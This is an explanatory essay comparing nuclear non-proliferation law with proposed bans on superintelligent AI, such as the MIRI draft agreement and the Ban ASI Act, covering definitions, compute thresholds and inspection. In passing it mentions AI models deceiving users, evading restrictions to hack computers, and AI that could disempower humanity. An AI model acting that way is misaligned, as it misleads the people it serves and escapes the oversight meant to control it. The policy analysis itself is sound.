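# Bans on secret nuclear weapons programmes as a model for banning advanced AI development

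## Nuclear non-proliferation law and the proposed AI bans

Nuclear non-proliferation law is the set of treaties, inspections and national statutes that states use to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Its central treaty is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed banning artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None of their proposals is law. Several borrow from the nuclear rules, in one case article by article. Judging whether this borrowing can work requires some knowledge of how the nuclear rules fit together and what a developer needs to build an AI model.

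### The layers of nuclear law

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return keeps the right to use nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later left, and it also built them.

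A promise of this kind means little unless somebody checks it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking. States founded the agency in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT took effect, so the treaty's negotiators could give the work to an existing body. They left the technical details of inspection to separate agreements between the agency and each non-nuclear-weapon state. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on visits, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Together, these measures are called IAEA safeguards. They resemble a financial audit more than a police investigation, and the agency cannot arrest anyone.

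The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds governments, so an engineer who sells weapon designs, or a company that ships parts to a secret plant, commits a crime only where a state's own laws make it one. The nuclear system therefore needs a treaty that restricts what states may do, an inspectorate that checks them, and domestic laws that apply to the people and firms inside each state's borders.

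A clandestine programme is prohibited weapons work that a state or group hides from inspectors and other states. American weapons laboratories keep many secrets, but their work is not clandestine in this sense because the NPT does not forbid the United States to have nuclear weapons. A civilian reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon state is lawful while the state declares it and inspectors can account for its fuel. The state can cheat by moving declared material into weapons work, which specialists call diversion, or by building a separate facility that it never declares. No AI project is yet clandestine in the equivalent sense, because none of the proposed bans is in force. A company that secretly trains a powerful model today may be breaking a reporting rule somewhere, but it is not breaking a ban on superintelligence.

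### Making and running an AI model

Developers build a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do, from data, algorithms and chips. The data are mostly text, computer code and images. The algorithms determine how the model learns from the data. The chips are specialised processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel.

Developers bring the three together in a training run. Software feeds data through a large network of adjustable numbers, measures how far the output is from the target, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the developers stop it. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Later stages, known as post-training, adapt it to particular uses such as writing software. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights.

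*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern AI models have hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, and that no engineer writes them by hand or can tell from them why a model behaves as it does. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but an inspector enforcing an AI ban would learn very little about what a model can do from its file of weights, and would have to run tests on it.

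The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip is rated at 990 trillion operations a second, so a single one running at full speed would need about 128 years to train R1. Two thousand of them running at half speed would need about a month and a half. This is why frontier training takes place in large clusters, and why most of the proposals start by counting chips.

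AI progress doesn't come only from chips. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed ceiling on the size of training runs would allow increasingly capable models over time. Anyone who wants the ceiling to keep limiting capability has to consider restricting research as well.

Running a finished model takes far fewer resources than training one. It requires a copy of the weights and enough chips to hold and process them, but not the training data or the original cluster. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty he had drafted with colleagues, Scher (2025) explained that chips in a large training run must keep exchanging updates, while separate groups of chips running a model hardly need to communicate. In principle, then, authorities could forbid large training runs and still let people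 use existing models.

Scher added that such a rule is enough only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, which he believed was the case in August 2025. If someone has, the limit has to be set elsewhere, because whoever holds the weights can keep running the model after training stops. It has since become harder to assume that no such model exists. When the American lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill in September 2026, they described the models already in use as able to hack into computers and automate AI research.

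### Four proposals and their legal status

Nuclear non-proliferation law combines a treaty, an inspectorate and national statutes, all of them in force. Each of the four AI proposals covers some of these elements. One is a full treaty with inspections, two are national bills that would also commit a government to seek a treaty, and one is a public appeal.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It is a private proposal with no legal force. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), for decades if necessary. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and require approval for runs in a range below that limit. They would locate existing AI chips, track new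 ones from the factory and monitor how they are used. They would also ban research that advances ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would use export controls, sanctions and, if needed, direct disruption of projects against non-members. Scher and colleagues propose wide membership because they estimate that a narrower halt would be short. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, and that it does not yet have the necessary political support.

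US Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Ban ASI Act) on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban ASI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and make international agreements against ASI the policy of the United States. The agency would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to it before development and obtain its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and much of the criticism has focused on the breadth of that list. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass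 in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

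The British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time that day, covers it alongside the American plan. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text. Its published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists the bill's purposes as preventing the development of artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitoring and restricting its precursors, and securing "demonstrable progress" towards an international prohibition. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government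 declined and is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. The bill will probably never become law. Private members' bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

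The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 is the shortest and least specific of the four. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised it, and its prominent signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. The statement is a petition without legal force and contains no thresholds, inspections or penalties. It is useful to the other three as evidence that people well beyond MIRI and ControlAI support a ban in principle.

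### Three uses of the nuclear comparison

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often make different arguments, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

Some proposed AI bans use nuclear law as a template for drafting. The clearest example is the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which has a commentary that sets historical precedents beside the proposed articles. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material. According to the commentary, many of the draft's numbers would in practice belong outside the main text, just as the details of nuclear inspection sit in separate agreements between the IAEA and each state. Other parts of the treaty draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty and the arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow, all of which the commentary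 cites. The MIRI draft agreement starts with a council of two, the United States and China, while the website's treaty has a council of 15 with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The proposed AI bans differ from the NPT in two important ways. First, the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the website's draft forbids ASI to every party, including those with permanent seats on the council. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would have the most influence but no right to build what other parties may not. Second, an AI ban may be able to tolerate less failure. Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and many people still regard the treaty as a success because the number might have been far higher. The website's commentary rejects that standard for AI and treats a single ASI in the hands of a non-member as comparable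 in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, an AI ban with the NPT's record would have failed four times, so a ban that borrows the NPT's machinery would have to work much better than the NPT has so far.

The comparison also serves as proof that such bans are feasible. Here Scher is more careful than many of his allies. In his 2025 talk he went through nuclear arms control, the NPT, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wanted these precedents to answer people who think it absurd to regulate AI development at all. He warned against reading them as a sign that the job would be normal or easy, and he listed several ways in which AI differs:

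- Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI.
- A more powerful AI model is both more useful and more dangerous, whereas a warhead is easier to tell apart from a power station.
- Most people already regard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, and there is no such agreement about AI.
- The money at stake is far larger. Scher set a market of about $10 billion for the ozone-depleting chemicals against Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion. A market and a share value are different things, but the gap is wide enough for his point to survive.

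One of the differences he identifies favours an AI ban. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but an ASI that nobody can control would threaten its builder as well as everyone else. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat. The argument works only if governments believe it, but President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported.

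The precedents have also weakened. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting long-range weapons. He still thinks the comparison is worth making, mainly because the NPT helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons and a global framework could do something similar for dangerous AI. Others he discusses regard nuclear analogies as a distraction from what is new about AI. McNamara's case is modest, because a stigma can discourage a government from starting a programme but does not help others detect one.

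Feasibility also depends on timing. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then, but cautioned that advances in AI could undermine it. They aimed to stop advanced AI development before AI could automate AI research. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated a year later that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The plan may still be workable, but the conditions it was designed for are disappearing.

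Politicians more often use the comparison to convey how serious the danger is. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors of the Ban ASI Act describe its prison terms as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sobel, arguing for a separate amendment on emergency shutdown powers, warned that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts" (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Claims like these bear on how severe a law should be but not on whether it would work, because one danger can leave traces that an inspector can find while an equally grave one leaves almost none.

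### What a working ban has to settle

A ban on nuclear weapons and a ban on ASI both have to settle how to define, detect and punish violations. Each answer limits the next, because inspectors need a legal definition of what to look for, and courts can only punish violations that have been detected.

1. What does the law forbid, and how early on the way to the finished product does the prohibition begin?
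2. Which ingredient can authorities count and control, as they count uranium and plutonium?
3. How would anyone discover a site or project that its owners never declared?
4. Who answers for a violation: the company, the official who ordered it or the scientist who did the work?
5. How far can a government restrict research and publication?
6. What can other states do about a government that cheats or refuses to join?
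7. Why would a state accept the ban in the first place, and what might lead it to leave?

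## How each ban defines the forbidden activity

In Article II, the central promise of the NPT, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, not to accept them from anyone else, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The treaty defines neither "manufacture" nor "nuclear weapon", so it does not fix the step at which a state working towards a bomb breaks this promise. A state can enrich uranium, learn to cast it as metal and study how explosives compress a sphere, and so do much of the work for a bomb without assembling one.

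### The test of purpose in nuclear law

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that any general definition could cover every case, so he gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a test in July 1968. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, provided the work was under IAEA safeguards. Foster spoke for the US government and could not bind other members, but lawyers still start from his answer when they discuss what Article II forbids.

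The NPT forbids nuclear explosive devices whatever their owner intends to do with them, but whether it forbids the steps towards one depends on their aim. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The negotiators included "other nuclear explosive devices" in Article II because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city.

Outsiders have to infer a government's aim, and they can disagree for years. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was violating Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Iran denied that it had ever had a weapons programme. Its enrichment plant at Natanz would have looked much the same whichever account was true.

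A test of purpose would work even less well for AI. Many AI laboratories openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, as Scher and colleagues note, so their own statements would be enough to convict them under Foster's test today. Once a ban was in force, they would stop announcing that aim. A company could truthfully describe the same training run as work on a medical research assistant, because one general-purpose model can serve both purposes. The people who want a ban also fear an accident more than a deliberate plot. Training can give a model abilities that its developers never sought, whereas reactor fuel becomes a bomb only if somebody decides to make one.

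### Purpose and quantity in the chemical and biological conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 define the weapons they ban partly by purpose. The biological convention bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The chemical convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Waterworks can therefore lawfully use chlorine by the tonne, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army loads it into a barrel bomb.

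The reference to quantity gives inspectors some evidence of purpose. A vaccine laboratory needs a small culture of anthrax, but a tonne of it has no medical use. The chemical convention goes further by listing specific chemicals in schedules. A member may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule.

A general rule can cover weapons that a treaty's lists don't yet include. The Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Using it was already unlawful because the convention covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Members added the Novichok agents to the strictest schedule the following year.

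An AI ban could copy this combination of a broad prohibition and a technical list that members can amend. But it could not rely on quantity in the same way, because a company training a commercial assistant may use as much computation as one trying to build ASI. A leading laboratory may be doing both with the same model.

### The case for precise precursors

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The term usually means AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, argues that the campaigners' definition fails as law because a rule that depends on extinction applies only after extinction, when nobody is left to enforce it. She wants the law to prohibit the features that make such a catastrophe possible,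 and to attach liability to them before any harm occurs. One of her models is European data protection law, under which regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody intended a breach.

A court can find that something "could" cause a disaster before it does, and safety regulators regularly make such findings. This would be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about whether any given system could lead to extinction, and a prosecutor would have to settle that disagreement in court for each model.

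Hernandez also answers a writer who asked whether vagueness matters, given that courts apply vague terms all the time. She replies that society can absorb courts' mistakes in ordinary law. Confusing murder with manslaughter is a serious wrong, but the country survives it. She compares AI companies with multinationals that avoid most of the tax the law intended them to pay while stopping just short of evasion. A ban on AGI that companies could avoid to the same degree would be worthless.

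She expected legislators to treat AI as a product safety issue, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act prohibits selling or using certain systems, such as those that manipulate people into harming themselves, but it does not stop companies from developing them internally. The usual penalty is a fine. She was partly wrong, because a year later Sanders and Casar proposed a ban that covers development and carries prison terms. It remains a bill, so she may still be right about what legislatures will pass.

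She suggests, only as illustrations, that the threshold could be the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. She warns that if specialists do not define such thresholds, policymakers will choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably computation, and companies will then optimise against that number. She uses nuclear treaties to show that better definitions are possible.

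### What the nuclear numbers do in law

Hernandez attributes the success of nuclear treaties to limits on specific precursors. She gives three real examples but misdescribes how each one works: 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, and a ban on tests of any yield.

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a "significant quantity", meaning an amount from which it cannot exclude that somebody could make a bomb. Inspectors use these figures to plan their work, including how large a loss they must be able to detect. The figures do not limit how much a state may own. Japan lawfully keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over a thousand times the significant quantity. A state that diverted a smaller amount into a weapon, such as 4 kg of plutonium, would still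 violate Article II.

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among exporting countries. Its members agree to a strong presumption against exporting missiles and drones above those figures. The guidelines are political commitments and do not forbid anyone to build such missiles at home.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define the term. Governments have interpreted the ban as a "zero yield" standard. The treaty still lacks ratifications that it needs to take effect, including those of the United States and China.

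Hernandez's history therefore doesn't support her conclusion. The NPT doesn't define its central verb. Governments interpret it by looking at an activity's purpose, and the precise numbers help inspectors and export officials apply it. Requiring a perfect definition before an AI ban would demand more than the nuclear negotiators had.

Some nuclear agreements define what they forbid with precise limits. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, in force from 1990, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer model for an AI ban. It capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, and it listed weapons-related work that Iran could not do, such as running computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices. The negotiators chose these limits after more than a decade of dispute about Iran's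 intentions. An AI ban would face a similar problem, because a developer's stated purpose proves little. That is a good reason to set precise limits, although they did not prevent the United States from leaving the Iran deal in 2018.

Nuclear limits also rest on unchanging physics. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on the design, but every design needs fissile material. Nobody has found an equivalent constant for AI, so drafters of AI bans have had to choose between measuring what a model can do and measuring how much computation went into it.

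### Defining AI by capability

The Ban ASI Act defines its target mainly by capability. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only equals a competent professional in many fields would fall under that wording, but not under a rule that requires it to exceed humans in most. Even under the narrower version, a court would have to decide which cognitive tasks to include, how to weight them and which humans to use for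 comparison. A system that beats the average adult at most written examinations may still do worse than a specialist at running a long project.

Testing for the power to disempower humanity is harder still, since nobody can run the full test. Evaluators would instead look for component skills, such as breaking into computers or misleading the people in charge. The bill calls these skills superintelligence precursor characteristics. Reason reported that the definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also named giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing,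 possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

This is close to what Hernandez asked for, because the bill prohibits precursors, applies before any harm occurs and includes deception, one of her examples. But a list of precursors is far from a precise threshold. A laboratory can identify a chemical precursor, whereas a trait such as deceptiveness comes in degrees, and the result depends on how evaluators question the model. Scher and colleagues point to evidence that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so a prohibition on any capacity to deceive would catch ordinary chatbots. A prohibition on *systematic* deception would need a score, a test and somebody to keep both up to date.

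The British bill would also restrict precursors, and whoever applied it would face the same questions about which abilities count and how strong they must be.

### Defining AI by the size of the training run

The MIRI draft agreement avoids most of these arguments by regulating the amount of computation. It limits whole training runs and sets a separate limit for post-training, because a developer can improve an existing model considerably without repeating the original run.

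Two American bills also use computation, for different purposes. Stan reported that the Ban ASI Act combines its capability tests with a temporary pause on systems above a certain size. According to a summary by Congress Docket, an earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, which it also defines by size.

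| Training computation | Consequence | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | MIRI draft agreement |
| Above 10²³ FLOP in post-training | Prohibition | MIRI draft agreement |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP in total | Prohibition | MIRI draft agreement |
| 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Pause until a new department has set rules | Ban ASI Act |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Federal evaluation | Hawley bill |

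The limit on total training in the Hawley bill's definition is a hundred times higher than in the strictest prohibition. The limits differ partly because crossing them has different consequences, and a government can set a lower limit when crossing it leads to paperwork rather than prison. They also differ because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, as Scher and colleagues concede. They chose a low figure because they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low, and they would let the parties change it later. Under the Hawley bill, the energy secretary could also propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

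Computation is a useful measure because officials can calculate it. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A hundred of them would take a little over two days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft agreement starts to require approval. Two thousand would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can estimate the total without judging whether the model is intelligent.

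A developer could evade a limit on training computation by stopping just below it, saving the weights and describing the next stage as a new run, so the law has to add the stages together. It also has to specify whether to count the computation that older models use to write training data for new ones. The recitals of the European AI Act include both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total.

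Under the MIRI draft agreement, the parties presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at ASI. An accuser therefore has to prove only that the training took place, exceeded the limit and was unauthorised, whereas Foster's test requires the accuser to gather facts about what a government was trying to do.

The clause's presumption lets the parties treat a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP as an attempt to build ASI and act without waiting for evidence about motives. Such a run violates the agreement whatever its aim, but the presumption affects how the parties can respond. A breach of a technical limit might normally lead to a complaint and a correction, while the draft contemplates disrupting projects that pursue ASI.

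AI law already contains presumptions of this kind. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer may present evidence to the contrary. If the presumption is wrong, a company takes on some unnecessary safety duties. A wrong presumption in a treaty backed by force could do much more harm, as Iraq's case suggests. The UN Security Council required Iraq to show that it had disarmed, and American and British leaders treated the gaps in its accounts as signs of concealment. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An AI treaty that relies on a presumption should give the accused government a quick way to show what it trained, for instance by handing over the model and the training records.

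### One model under three definitions

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120B model in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A law that bans any AI that could lead to human extinction would probably not be applied to this model. Anyone has been able to download it for more than a year, and no disaster has followed. A prosecutor would have to argue that it might still contribute to one, perhaps as a component of some later system, and the defence would find many experts who disagree. The defence could make the same arguments for a model that really was dangerous, until it was too late to prevent a disaster.

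Under the Ban ASI Act, whether the model is banned depends on testing. It does not exceed humans in most domains, so it is not superintelligence as the bill defines it, and it is half the size at which the pause begins. But it would be banned under the precursor list if evaluators found that it could deceive people or that it gave real help to someone designing a biological weapon. The bill also prohibits possession, so everyone who had kept a copy of the model would then be holding a prohibited system. Nobody could know for certain whether the model was banned until someone had specified the tests.

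The MIRI draft agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, so no party could permit a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after the agreement took effect. People could keep using a model already trained at that size, because the draft is meant to preserve access to current AI. They could also adapt it, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, a fiftieth of the original amount.

The example also shows a drawback of the simple rule. If a government secretly repeated this run under the agreement, the other parties would presume that it was trying to build ASI, even though a run of this size in 2025 produced nothing of the kind. The drafters can reply that methods improve, and that the same computation could produce something much more powerful in a few years. That is a fair reason for a cautious limit, but the parties would still sometimes accuse a government of seeking superintelligence when it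 had only built an improved chatbot.

### The objection that the bill would outlaw existing AI

In November 2026 Reason argued that the Ban ASI Act would criminalise companies for AI they already sell. The argument relies on the sponsors' own description of current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which the bill lists as precursors. If that description is accurate, the bill would prohibit those models.

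Reason acknowledges that people could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but points out that the word does not qualify "automate". The bill's defenders could argue that automating "the process" of research means taking over all of it, from choosing the question to checking the result, and a model that writes code for human researchers would not meet that standard. On the broader reading, a model that automates any step would count, and programmers have used such models for years. A judge could choose either reading, which is a serious defect in a criminal law because American courts strike down criminal statutes when ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid.

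Supporters had offered a more general defence before Reason's article appeared. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right about the law. Drug regulators, for example, decide whether a medicine is safe and effective, although neither term can be defined by a number. But a drug company normally gets the regulator's decision before it sells the medicine. Expert judgement would answer Reason's objection if the proposed department had to publish its tests and rule on a model before anyone faced prosecution, but it is a much weaker answer if a company first learns at trial that its model had a prohibited trait.

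Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, Roll Call reported. This is true of the pause, which has a size limit, but it does not answer the objection, because the precursor ban applies to models of any size. The sponsors could also accept the objection and say that today's most capable models should be illegal. That would be consistent with calling them dangerous, but the bill would then ban current products as well as guard against future ones.

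Other critics also worry about how far the bill reaches. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and can imagine a pause of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Casar's later idea of a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI would narrow the target, but it would need a definition of "recursive self-improvement". The present bill lacks one and, according to Reason, uses the phrase once, without explanation.

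### Banning something before it exists

Another objection is that nobody can sensibly ban superintelligence because nobody has built it. The NPT is not a precedent for banning something that does not yet exist, because its negotiators knew what a nuclear weapon was and five countries had tested one.

Better evidence comes from a 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states added to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to it before any army had made such weapons a normal part of its arsenal, and they judged the weapon inhumane before it had blinded thousands of soldiers.

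The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers supports banning a technology before it is in wide use, but it does not show how to define one that nobody understands. Blinding lasers already existed in 1995, when a Chinese company offered one for sale, and the United States had been developing its own. The negotiators could describe the weapon by its design because engineers knew what a laser meant to blind people would look like, whereas no one can describe the design of an ASI. The protocol also does not prohibit research, production or possession, and it exempts blindness that results incidentally from other military lasers, such as range-finders.

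The ban on human cloning is a closer match. In 2001 the British Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Nobody had cloned a human being, but Parliament did not need to define a clone or predict what one would be like, because it prohibited a step that anyone trying to produce one would have to take. The training limits in the MIRI draft agreement likewise restrict a step towards ASI. They are weaker because nobody has shown that building an ASI requires a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas cloning a person requires a pregnancy.

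## Fissile material compared with chips, model weights and algorithms

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nuclear inspectors therefore spend most of their effort tracking this material. Under a ban on advanced AI development, inspectors might similarly focus on chips, model weights or algorithms.

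### Why fissile material suits control

No one can mine bomb material directly. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. A state that wants a bomb must either enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, or irradiate uranium in a reactor and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel (reprocessing). Both routes take specialised plants and tonnes of raw material. The IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity.

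Inspectors can also measure the material. It is radioactive, so instruments can often assess it through a container wall. A laboratory can measure its enrichment from a tiny sample. The agency can therefore rank materials by how much work it would take to make a weapon from them, and inspect those that need the least work most often. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's standard targets for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The table compares these targets with the agency's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

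| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The targets leave gaps, since a state that took plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts before the month was up. But drafters of an AI ban could not fill in such a table, because nobody knows how long it would take to get from a given cluster or model to ASI.

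### Accounting for plutonium

To check a plutonium plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and subtract what they measure at the end:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

At a plant that handles whole items such as fuel rods, the difference between the material recorded and the material found should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or a theft. At a reprocessing plant, the difference is almost never zero. The plant chops up spent fuel and dissolves it in acid, and the plutonium then flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Some of it sticks to the equipment, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error.

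The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is the agency's largest inspection job of this kind so far. The plant could separate as much as 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002). This capacity is still only planned, because Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

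The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation) when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium accounts. The agency set this value in the 1970s and regards it as achievable in normal operation. For 8,000 kg of plutonium, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose the plant starts a year with 200 kg in its tanks, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If the operator measures only 220 kg, the missing 80 kg could be material for ten bombs or an ordinary measurement error, and no one can tell which from the accounts alone.

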